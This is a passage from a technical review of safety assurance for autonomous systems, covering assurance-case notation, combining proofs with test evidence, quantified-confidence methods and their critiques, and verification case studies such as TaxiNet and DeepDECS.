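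The method also doesn't establish whether AutoCert itself can be trusted. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that researchers later added patterns to AdvoCATE that state a tool's assumptions, guarantees and conditions of use.

### Rerunning proofs when the design changes

After a design changes, its safety case can still cite a proof about the earlier version. Yan and colleagues address this problem with a method for RoboChart, a language for modelling robot software as state machines. An engineer writes each requirement by filling in a sentence template. Software turns the sentence into a formal property, checks it against the RoboChart model using one of three verification tools, and replaces the old evidence in the assurance case with the new result. If the check fails, the software records the failure,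 so the diagram no longer shows the outdated proof as support.

They tried the method on four robots with 12 formal properties in total. One requirement for a mail-delivery robot was that its probability of running out of power at any given office should be below 0.5. A probabilistic model checker confirmed this for eight offices, exploring 643,972 states in about 40 seconds for each. The model checker could not handle the real-valued quantities in an underwater vehicle's safety monitor, so they used a theorem prover to show that the monitor's software cannot deadlock.

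Generating the properties and updating the evidence took less than a second per robot, excluding verification. Filling in a template took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. Engineers no longer had to spend 3 to 10 minutes writing each formal property by hand, or a minute or two updating each claim. The method therefore saves little time on a first run and is most useful when the model changes but the requirements do not.

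A person still has to start the rerun, look up the cause of any failure in the verification tool, and attach the theorem prover's results to the assurance case by hand. The proofs concern the RoboChart model, so the argument still needs evidence that the robot's code matches the model. The method also does not yet include tests. After a change to the shuttle's planner, it could place a new proof next to a road-test log from the previous version, and the diagram would not show that the log was out of date unless someone had recorded the version.

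The templates can also make a property sound stronger than it is. One has the form "When event A occurs, event B shall also be seen". The formal version forbids other events between A and B but, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, does not require B ever to happen. If the shuttle's engineers used this template for "when perception reports an obstacle within stopping distance, full braking shall also be seen", a monitor that froze after the report would still satisfy the formal version. Another template sets a deadline for B and would rule this out. The engineer has to know the difference, because the goal in the assurance case may be written only as a claim that the software implements the requirement.

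### Checking the reasoning

All these methods organise evidence, but GSN does not check whether a conclusion follows from it. Software can detect a loop or an unsupported goal, but it cannot determine from the diagram whether a clean test log is enough for the claim above it. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues point out that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain, and that GSN cannot show how probable.

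One response is to make the notation more formal. Yan and colleagues describe Isabelle/SACM, which represents an assurance case inside a theorem prover. The prover can then check the case for logical consistency, and proofs can be linked to it directly. Others have formalised ways of dividing a goal into narrower goals that together logically imply it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in a summary of Assurance 2.0, take a less restrictive approach that allows only five kinds of argument step. Each step usually has a side-claim, which states why the narrower claims are enough. In the shuttle's case, the side-claim for the top step would have to state why a proof about reported obstacles and a measured miss rate together show that the collision rate is acceptable.

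Formal checking can reveal a missing premise but not a false one. If the engineers add the premise that perception reports every obstacle, the argument becomes valid, but the shuttle still hits the grey bollard, which perception fails to report.

Another response is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A video of the shuttle hitting the bollard would rebut the claim that it stops for every stationary obstacle. Discovering that all the brake tests took place on dry roads would undercut the claim about wet-weather braking, even if the brakes turned out to be good enough.

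In version 3 of the GSN standard, a dashed arrow marks a challenge to any element or link, and a cross marks an element or link that a challenge has defeated. Engineers can also challenge a challenge, which leaves a record of how they answered it. SCSC relates the addition of these symbols to the criticism of biased safety cases made by the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that changing the process would improve safety cases more than new notation would. To counter confirmation bias, his method has engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

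A search for defeaters can uncover false premises that a logic checker would accept, but the results depend on who searches. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with outside experts to look for defeaters in their templates. This makes the team less likely to overlook weaknesses in its own argument, but a diagram may still show no open challenges only because nobody searched for long enough.

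## How much confidence two lines of argument give together

An assessor who searches for defeaters and finds no serious ones still has to decide how confident to be in the claim. Suppose a proof alone would make the assessor 90% confident, and a test campaign alone would do the same. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) call two such arguments independent if together they give 99% confidence, because the two 10% doubts then multiply to 1%. They think real arguments are unlikely to behave this way. Even physicists, who check each other's work around the world, overestimated for more than a century how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

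Each line of argument, or leg, has its own weakness. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the testing leg is 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000, provided that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure of those assumptions, and treats the claim as false whenever they fail, the doubt about the claim becomes 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2%. More testing cannot bring it below 1%. For the proof leg, the only doubt is whether the formal specification captures what the engineers want. Two legs are combined in the hope that each makes up for the other's weakness, and the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55 suggested building such an argument from a proof and statistical tests.

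### A network of six variables

Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined this hope in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. The claim is again that the pfd is at most one in 1,000.

| Variable | Meaning | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
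| *Z* | Whether the specification is correct | Nothing else in the network |
| *O* | Whether the test oracle is correct | *Z* |
| *S* | The system's true pfd, which may be zero | *Z* |
| *V* | Whether the proof succeeds | *Z* and *S* |
| *T* | Whether all the tests pass | *O* and *S* |
| *C* | Whether the assessor accepts the claim | *V* and *T* |

The assessor observes only *V* and *T*, and uses them to revise beliefs about *Z*, *O* and *S*. For each combination of values, the network gives a probability by multiplication:

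P(*Z*) × P(*O* | *Z*) × P(*S* | *Z*) × P(*V* | *S*, *Z*) × P(*T* | *S*, *O*).

To find the doubt that remains after both legs succeed, the assessor adds these products for every case where the pfd is above one in 1,000 and divides the sum by the total for all cases.

Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that any system would pass a proof against a wrong specification, and would pass tests judged by a wrong oracle. The chance that an imperfect system with a pfd of *s* passes each leg is therefore as follows, where ξ is the small chance that a proof against a correct specification misses a fault.

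| Specification | Oracle | Chance of passing the proof | Chance of passing *n* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ξ | (1 − *s*)ⁿ |
| Right | Wrong | ξ | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | (1 − *s*)ⁿ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

A bad system is certain to pass both legs only when the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Engineers often derive the oracle from the specification, as they do when they use the shuttle monitor's specification to generate its tests, so if one is wrong, the other tends to be wrong too.

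In one of Littlewood and Wright's calculations, an assessor is 80% sure of the specification, the proof method never errs when the specification is correct, and the system passes 4,602 tests. If the oracle is still right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, even though the proof, the test log and the doubt about the specification are the same. This shared error has the same effect as the common doubt *C* in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two channels.

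### How much the second leg adds

In an example that Littlewood and Wright call reasonably plausible, either line of argument alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%, which they describe as a reduction to one third. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the arguments were independent, would have given 1.4%.

Even the 4.5% depends on the odd assumption that the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong. The probabilities listed in the paper imply this, although its text describes the link between specification and oracle as positive. Using other links in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives higher figures.

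| Link between specification and oracle | Chance that the oracle is right if the specification is right | Chance that the oracle is right if the specification is wrong | Doubt after both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 38% | 71% | 4.5% |
| No link | 50% | 50% | 6.9% |
| Equally strong link in the other direction | 62% | 29% | 9.1% |

The doubt after a single leg is 12% or 13% in every row. A shared specification would normally produce the kind of link in the bottom row, so a reduction of about a quarter is a fairer estimate from this example than two thirds.

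Littlewood and Wright's other examples, which do have a positive link, give similar results. An assessor who is 80% sure of the specification and 80% sure of the oracle is left with 12% doubt after the proof alone, 7.4% after the tests alone and 6.2% after both. If the assessor is only 40% sure of each, the figures are 23%, 20% and 19%. In these two cases, adding the proof to the tests removes between a twentieth and a sixth of the doubt.

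### How a successful proof can lower confidence

In this network, a proof that would raise confidence on its own can even lower it when added to successful tests. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is right and thinks the system is probably reliable, but gives it less than a 1% chance of being perfect. The system then passes 10,006 tests, and the proof succeeds.

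| Evidence | Chance that the specification is wrong | Confidence that the pfd is at most one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034% | 80.0% |
| Proof only | 3.9% | 96.6% |
| Tests only | 0.042% | 99.96% |
| Proof and tests | 3.7% | 96.7% |

After the tests, only 0.037% doubt remains. If the oracle is right, a system with a pfd above one in 1,000 would almost never pass so many tests, so nearly all of this doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, which would make the test results meaningless.

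Then the proof succeeds. If the specification is right, the chance of this was only about 1%, because the assessor thought the system was very unlikely to be perfect, and in this example a proof against a correct specification almost always exposes an imperfect system. If the specification is wrong, the proof was certain to succeed. Success is therefore about 90 times as likely under a wrong specification, which raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.042% to 3.7%.

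In that case the oracle is almost certainly wrong as well, so the clean test record no longer supports the claim. The assessor also believes a system built to a wrong specification has an almost 90% chance of missing the target. Doubt about the claim therefore rises to 3.3%.

The assessor begins with a 20% doubt, most of it about the system being unreliable even though its specification is correct. When there are no tests, a successful proof raises confidence by removing that part of the doubt. Once tests have removed it, the proof does little except make the assessor more suspicious of the specification.

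Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce the effect. Assuming that a wrong specification always leads to a successful proof exaggerates the effect but isn't necessary for it. If a wrong specification led to a successful proof only one time in 20, the doubt would still rise more than fourfold, to about 0.17%.

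A successful proof is a reason to suspect the specification only if success is more likely with a wrong specification than with a right one. Engineers usually repair a program until its proof succeeds, so eventual success is expected even with a right specification and gives little reason to suspect it. A complicated program that passes at the first attempt gives more reason. Engineers can then challenge the specification, as Rushby recommends.

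Successful tests can also lower confidence when there is no proof. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor comes to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. They found no case in which successful tests lowered confidence when added to a successful proof, and they conjecture that their model rules this out. They proved the conjecture for a claim of perfection. The gain can still be tiny. In one example, 19,921 successful tests raised confidence from 67.018% to 67.025%.

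### Formulas for different kinds of support

Building a network like this for every step of a large safety case would take a lot of work. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) offer simpler formulas for calculating confidence step by step, from the evidence up to the top claim. Confidence is the assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence.

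Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method was to multiply the confidences of the sub-claims or, more cautiously, to add up the doubts. Both calculations treat every sub-claim as one more thing that could go wrong. With 20 sub-claims at 95% each, multiplying gives 36% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts leaves none. The results were always very low and hardly reflected the structure of the argument, even where several sub-claims supported the same point in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore no longer recommend either calculation for general use, though they keep both for special cases and as a warning that part of an argument needs a closer look.

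The new method measures how much of the doubt about the parent claim the sub-claims remove. An assessor imagines all the situations in which the parent claim would be false and considers which of them each sub-claim rules out. The right formula depends on how much the situations ruled out by different sub-claims overlap. In the table below, *c* stands for confidence and *d* for doubt, and the three sub-claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

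| Relationship between sub-claims | Example from the shuttle | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each addresses the whole claim by a different method | A proof, tests and a code review of the monitor | 1 − *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ | 99.7% |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the claim | Stationary obstacles, moving obstacles and falls inside the shuttle | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ | 86.5% |
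| Contained: one covers everything that the others cover | A large test campaign that includes two smaller ones | The largest *c* | 90% |
| Cumulative: each depends on the one before | Perception reports the obstacle, the monitor commands braking and the brakes stop the shuttle | *c*₁ × P(*c*₂ given *c*₁) × P(*c*₃ given both) | 76.1% |

In the partitioned case, each weight *w* is one part's share of the total risk, here 50%, 30% and 20%, and each *c* is the confidence within that part. The cumulative result uses conditional confidences of 89% and 95%. For the same three sub-claims, the old methods give an overall confidence of 61.2% by multiplication and 55% by adding the doubts.

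After applying one of these formulas, the assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's side-claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis gives 90%, leaving doubts of 5% and 10%. The product of the doubts is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, the final confidence is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5%.

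Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. In the example, the combined confidence of 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although nothing suggests that the static analysis weakened the case. The figure drops because the multiplication counts the claim as false whenever the two methods are not independent. Even if they overlapped completely, the formula for contained sub-claims would still give 95%. An assessor whose only worry is overlap could therefore calculate 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, which is about 99%.

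The formula for diverse sub-claims, by contrast, understates doubt when the legs share a specification. In Littlewood and Wright's example with doubts of 12% and 7.4%, it gives a combined doubt of 0.9%, while the Bayesian network gives 6.2%. The formula for contained sub-claims comes much closer, at 7.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it as a cautious choice when nobody can justify independence, and they recommend a Bayesian network where the dependencies are complicated. But even this formula can overstate confidence, because it takes the confidence from each leg as fixed. In the example with 10,006 tests, the tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding the successful proof lowered it to 96.7%.

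### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor who knows nothing about a claim and one who has strong but evenly balanced evidence may both give it a probability of 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the assessor leave some of the probability uncommitted. If an assessor assigns 70% to "true" and 10% to "false" and leaves 20% uncommitted, the belief in the claim is 70% and its plausibility, the highest probability the evidence allows, is 90%. The theory also has a rule for combining evidence from independent sources, and researchers have proposed many alternatives to that rule.

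Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related system called Subjective Logic, in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, they usually set belief to *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty to 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Eighteen favourable observations and none against give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

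They contribute a single set of rules for the goals, evidence and assumptions in a GSN diagram and the links between them. The assessor gives each item of evidence an opinion consisting of these three numbers. For each link, the assessor states how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how strongly if it is false. The rules then use one operation to combine sub-goals that must all hold, another for alternative sub-goals, and a third for several pieces of evidence supporting one goal.

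In a worked example, three items of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 produce a belief of 0.74 in the top-level claim, with disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. Even complete belief in all three items gives only 0.86, because every link in the argument adds a little uncertainty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their operations require independent evidence, and that safety cases often violate this requirement, for instance when different measurements come from the same dataset. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work, so the method does not yet handle a proof and a test oracle that share a specification.

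Bloomfield and Rushby also object to such methods because they think assessors who use them try to judge all at once whether an argument is logically sound, whether it survives challenge and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors settle the questions of logic and challenge before they calculate any confidence.

### Counterexamples to earlier methods

That separation is also their main defence against a critique from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, collected 12 methods from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer.

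Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the published example to check that they understood the method. They then changed the argument or its inputs, keeping the original weights and rules where possible, and looked for an implausible answer. They found at least one such answer for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was not suitable for adaptation.

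With six of the methods, strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. One example used a Dempster-Shafer method to assess an argument about 21 hazards, 20 of which had a formal verification result. When Graydon and Holloway changed one result from strong support to strong evidence against the claim, the overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 and the argument still counted as acceptable, even though that result might have concerned a hazard that would kill someone.

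Three methods gave different results depending on how the analyst divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards in the same example into one, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

Other failures were specific to one method. In one case, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Another method rated a hazard log based on whether the checker was independent and whether records of attendance and competence existed. Two engineers whose records showed a long history of incompetence could still earn the log a very high rating if they worked separately.

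Graydon and Holloway also doubted that some methods would work on a full-sized safety case. One method required at least 51 extra GSN elements for each item of evidence, and none of the papers identified a trustworthy source for the probabilities and weights that assessors must supply.

### Whether the new formulas escape the critique

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to these counterexamples one by one. Their answer on the hazard list is convincing. They treat the list's completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in that claim. If the argument about the listed hazards gives 90% confidence, overall confidence is 89.9% when confidence in the list's completeness is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. An assessor would reject an argument with an almost worthless list before calculating anything.

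Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on hidden weaknesses is only partly convincing. They accept that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. With 20 equally weighted sub-claims, 19 at 95% and one at 5%, the partitioned formula gives 90.5%. They reply that no assessor would accept the weak sub-claim as true, so the argument would fail the logical check and no one would do the calculation. The protection therefore depends on the assessor's yes-or-no judgement rather than the formula, and they give no minimum confidence for accepting a sub-claim. If 19 sub-claims stood at 99% and one passed the check at 70%, the formula would give 97.6%, and a manager would miss the 70% unless they looked at the figures for individual sub-claims.

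Bloomfield and Rushby discuss how dividing hazards affects average confidence. In their example, two equally weighted sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because real arguments divide at natural points and smaller pieces of evidence would earn less confidence. Their weighted formula is a better defence against this increase. If the ten parts share the original half of the risk, the result stays at 72.5% however finely the analyst divides them. This works only if the analyst can justify the weights by estimating how the total risk divides among the hazards.

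Graydon and Holloway anticipated replies of this kind. They warned that anyone who dismisses a counterexample by calling its inputs implausible risks the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which a person protects a general claim by refusing to count the exceptions. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method and suggested three tests for it:

- Different people who assess the same argument should reach similar results.
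- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should receive similar scores.
- Systems with higher scores should turn out to have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby report no such tests. Their reply shows that a careful user can avoid the absurd results, but not that claims with a calculated confidence of 95% are true 95% of the time. They propose modest uses: comparing arguments, seeing where more effort would help, and deciding how much less evidence a lower-risk item needs. Rough relative figures may be enough for these. The report gives no grounds for putting the shuttle into service just because its calculated confidence has passed a threshold.

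### What assessors do in practice

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases. The interviewees used peer review, the search for defeaters and checklists most often. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the interviewees doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" or that the results would be trustworthy. Herd and colleagues describe practical use of quantitative confidence methods as still weak, and cite the extra effort and the lack of guidance as the main obstacles.

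Practitioners do use numbers in their claims. Some nuclear safety cases, for example, include a maximum probability of failure on demand (pfd) in the top claim, and engineers carry that figure down through the argument to the test evidence. But they seldom seem to calculate the probability that the argument as a whole is right. The interview studies are too small to show how common such calculations are across industries. An earlier one, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), had nine participants.

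Experiments on assessors are rarer still. Graydon and Holloway found empirical studies for only two of the 12 methods they examined. In one study, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students, in three groups, to rate on a verbal scale how strongly given premises supported a conclusion. When the same student judged the same step again, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 categories, depending on the type of argument. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 categories.

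The method therefore agreed with the students almost as well as they agreed with themselves. However, Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, which would tend to inflate the agreement. Students may also judge differently from experienced assessors, and nobody knew which answers were correct. The students' inconsistency matters for every method, because all of them start from such judgements.

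In the other study, Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed, and eight were neutral. These are opinions about a presentation, and the experts may have wanted to please the presenter. A test of accuracy would have had the experts assess arguments with known flaws, some using the method and others without it.

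Diemert's 2026 dissertation, *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, proposes another method for calculating confidence and checks, among other things, how stable and sensitive its results are as confidence passes up through an argument. These checks come close to testing Graydon and Holloway's requirement that small, unimportant differences between arguments should not change the score. Their requirement that the score be linked to accidents will be much harder to meet, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

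## Engineering case studies that join verified components to measured error rates

Suppose the campus shuttle meets an obstacle in its path once every 100 miles. Perception misses one obstacle in 100,000, and the planner fails to brake for one in 10,000 of those that perception reports. Without a monitor, the shuttle collides in about 11 of every 100,000 encounters, which is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per mile. The proved monitor brakes for every reported obstacle. If the brakes work and the obstacles stand still, the shuttle hits only the obstacles that perception misses, and the rate falls to 10⁻⁷ per mile, or one collision in 10 million miles.

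The engineers still have to show that perception misses no more than one obstacle in 100,000. By the zero-failure bound, that takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every 100 miles, the shuttle would have to drive 30 million miles. Demonstrating a collision rate of 10⁻⁷ per mile for the whole shuttle by testing alone would also take 30 million miles. On ordinary roads, the monitor makes the shuttle about 11 times safer, but its proof does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

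This approach reduces testing only if engineers can stage or simulate representative encounters and so skip the empty miles between them. At one encounter a minute, 300,000 encounters take 5,000 hours, while driving 30 million miles at 15 miles an hour takes 2 million hours. Staging would also shorten a test of the whole shuttle, but because of the proof, engineers need to test only perception against the obstacles. They can do this by replaying camera recordings without a vehicle, and the results remain valid if they rewrite the planner, though not if they retrain perception.

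### From a table of errors to a failure rate

The shuttle's calculation is simple because each missed obstacle means a collision. Other systems can recover from an error. For example, an aircraft that misjudges its position on a taxiway drifts a little, but it may correct its course after the next camera image. Engineers need a model of how the system behaves over time to find out how often such errors add up to an accident.

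Engineers usually start by running the perception network on labelled pictures and counting how often it mistakes each true situation for each other one. They then combine these frequencies with the exact rules of the controller and the vehicle's motion in a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. Finally, a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of reaching a bad state. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, favour statistical guarantees of this kind, carried from the component up to the system, because failures of learned components are too easy to find for anyone to believe the components are perfect.

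Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet looks at a picture and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. On 11,108 pictures, sorted into three headings, the network gave these answers:

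| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A two-move example shows how the errors combine. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. With this table and a similar one for position, the controller has about a 27% chance of wrongly turning it right on the first move. That leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right, with about a 4% chance that the next picture causes another right turn and takes the heading out of limits. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% chance of failing this way within two moves. The model checker adds up the probabilities of all such routes to failure, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 moves.

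The result is a theorem about the Markov chain, and the chain is only as accurate as the counts used to build it. The network never classified a left-heading aircraft as heading right, so the model assigns that error a probability of zero. With 2,101 pictures, the zero-failure bound would allow an error rate of up to one in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but these also omit errors that never occurred in the data, and the calculation could not go beyond four moves in two hours. The analysis assumes that the pictures are independent samples of what the aircraft will see and that these conditions do not change.

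That assumption fails when lighting varies. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the pictures into bright and dark, and found that TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of straying too far from the line in two stretches of 20 moves each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

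| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure applies to an aircraft whose lighting changes at random from one move to the next, which doesn't happen in practice. It is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. The shuttle's miss rate could likewise be much higher on dull afternoons than its average. Separate tables solve this only for conditions that someone has thought to separate. Within each table, the model still treats errors at successive moves as independent, whereas a real shadow on the taxiway would probably cause the same error several times in a row.

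Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for journeys whose conditions are unknown in advance. If every stretch has a failure probability of at most ε, and leaves a surviving aircraft in no worse a position than was assumed at the start, then the probability of failure over *k* stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1%, the bound for 100 stretches is 63%, so a long journey needs a very small failure probability per stretch.

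*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids measuring the network. It allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and looks for assumptions about them under which the aircraft stays safe. But as Watson and colleagues point out, methods that rely on such assumptions cannot establish how safe the system is when the network violates them, and a network that misreads three headings in ten will violate them often.

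### Designing a controller around the errors

The TaxiNet studies start from a fixed controller, but engineers who know the error rates can also choose a controller to suit them. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. An engineer writes a Markov model of the system as if perception were perfect, and software adds the measured errors. The software then searches for controllers that meet the stated limits, using a model checker to evaluate each candidate.

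DeepDECS also runs two quick checks on each of the network's answers. One tests whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%, and the other tests whether the answer is locally robust. Answers that pass are right more often, though passing doesn't prove them right, so the controller can act on those and be cautious about the rest.

Their first example is a simulated robot that may cross the path of another moving machine. The other machine is nearby 80% of the time and, when nearby, is on a collision course 25% of the time, so a robot that never waited would face a collision on 20% of its moves, above the limit of 10%. The network recognises 91% of collision courses and 78% of clear ones. If the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision and then looks again, these figures imply a collision on about 3% of moves, but the robot also wastes time waiting for machines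 that would have missed it. The confidence check helps with this because, when the path was clear, the network was right 95% of the time if its answer passed the check and 50% if it did not.

The second example comes from SafeSCAD, a University of York project on cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A neural network uses eye movements, heart rate and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a conventional controller decides when to alert the driver with light, sound or vibration. Calinescu and colleagues set limits, over a 45-minute trip, on both the danger from too few alerts and the nuisance from too many. When they designed controllers as if the network were always right, none met both limits. When they included the network's measured errors in their model, they found controllers that did.

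Calinescu and colleagues call these controllers "correct-by-construction", and the University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* presents the method as a source of assurance evidence. That correctness depends on error rates that the method treats as exact, regardless of the size of the test set. The driver data came from volunteers in a driving simulator, who may pay attention differently on a real motorway. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for the operating conditions the test data represent, and give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method so that the system can compute a new controller during operation after its network changes.

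### Several proof tools in one case

Other projects focus on combining different proof tools. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, designed a rover at NASA that inspects hot spots on an indoor grid and returns to recharge. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, built an assurance case for an underwater vehicle. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, verified software that makes driving decisions. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, used the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store.

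| Study | Object of the proofs | Sampled evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourbouh and colleagues | The rover's navigation and battery logic | No measured error rates | Obstacle and heat maps are correct |
| Wei and colleagues | A model of the vehicle's safety controller | Data from operation can update the case | The model matches the vehicle |
| Selvaraj | Decision and control software | Responses of existing code, used to build models of it | Sensors describe the traffic correctly |
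| Abeywickrama and colleagues | The robot's safety controller and its mission | None; the probabilities are constants | Those constants are right |

None of the four case studies joins its proofs to a measured rate of perception errors, but they show what is needed to get the proved part right. Bourbouh and colleagues began their rover study with a hazard analysis that identified 25 hazards, and they wrote 28 requirements in a restricted form of English that software translates into logic. The analysis led them to add a component that checks the map for contradictions, such as an obstacle on top of the charging station, though it would not detect an obstacle missing from the map. They also needed more than one prover, because a model checker ran out of time on some properties that they could prove in another system. The rover does not come from an actual mission, and they placed it indoors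 to keep its surroundings predictable.

Wei and colleagues repeat the familiar warning that a proof about a model needs an argument linking the model to the real system. The warning also applies to Selvaraj's software, which learns a model automatically by feeding inputs to the driving code and recording what the code does. A later proof covers every behaviour of the learned model, but the model is based on a finite number of trials.

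Selvaraj also studied two modelling errors that allow a faulty controller to pass a proof. In the first, the controller exploits the model. Suppose the shuttle's model allows only accelerations that keep the shuttle below 7 metres per second. If the controller commands a higher acceleration, the model has no permitted way to continue. The proof then succeeds because the model contains no future in which a collision could occur. In the second, nothing in the model tests the controller, for example because every obstacle appears far away. Selvaraj and his co-authors worked out conditions that rule out both errors, and an assessor could ask for these alongside the proof.

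The nuclear robot visits four waypoints and slows down or stops when radiation rises. Abeywickrama and colleagues used one tool to prove that its safety controller cannot deadlock, by exhaustively searching 209 states. They used a second tool, the model checker PRISM, to calculate the probabilities of events such as entering a forbidden zone. The model uses a risk of 1% per move for that event, which is not based on measurements. Over four moves, the total risk is at most 3.9%. If the real risk were 5% per move, the total would be at most 18.5%, and the deadlock proof would still hold.

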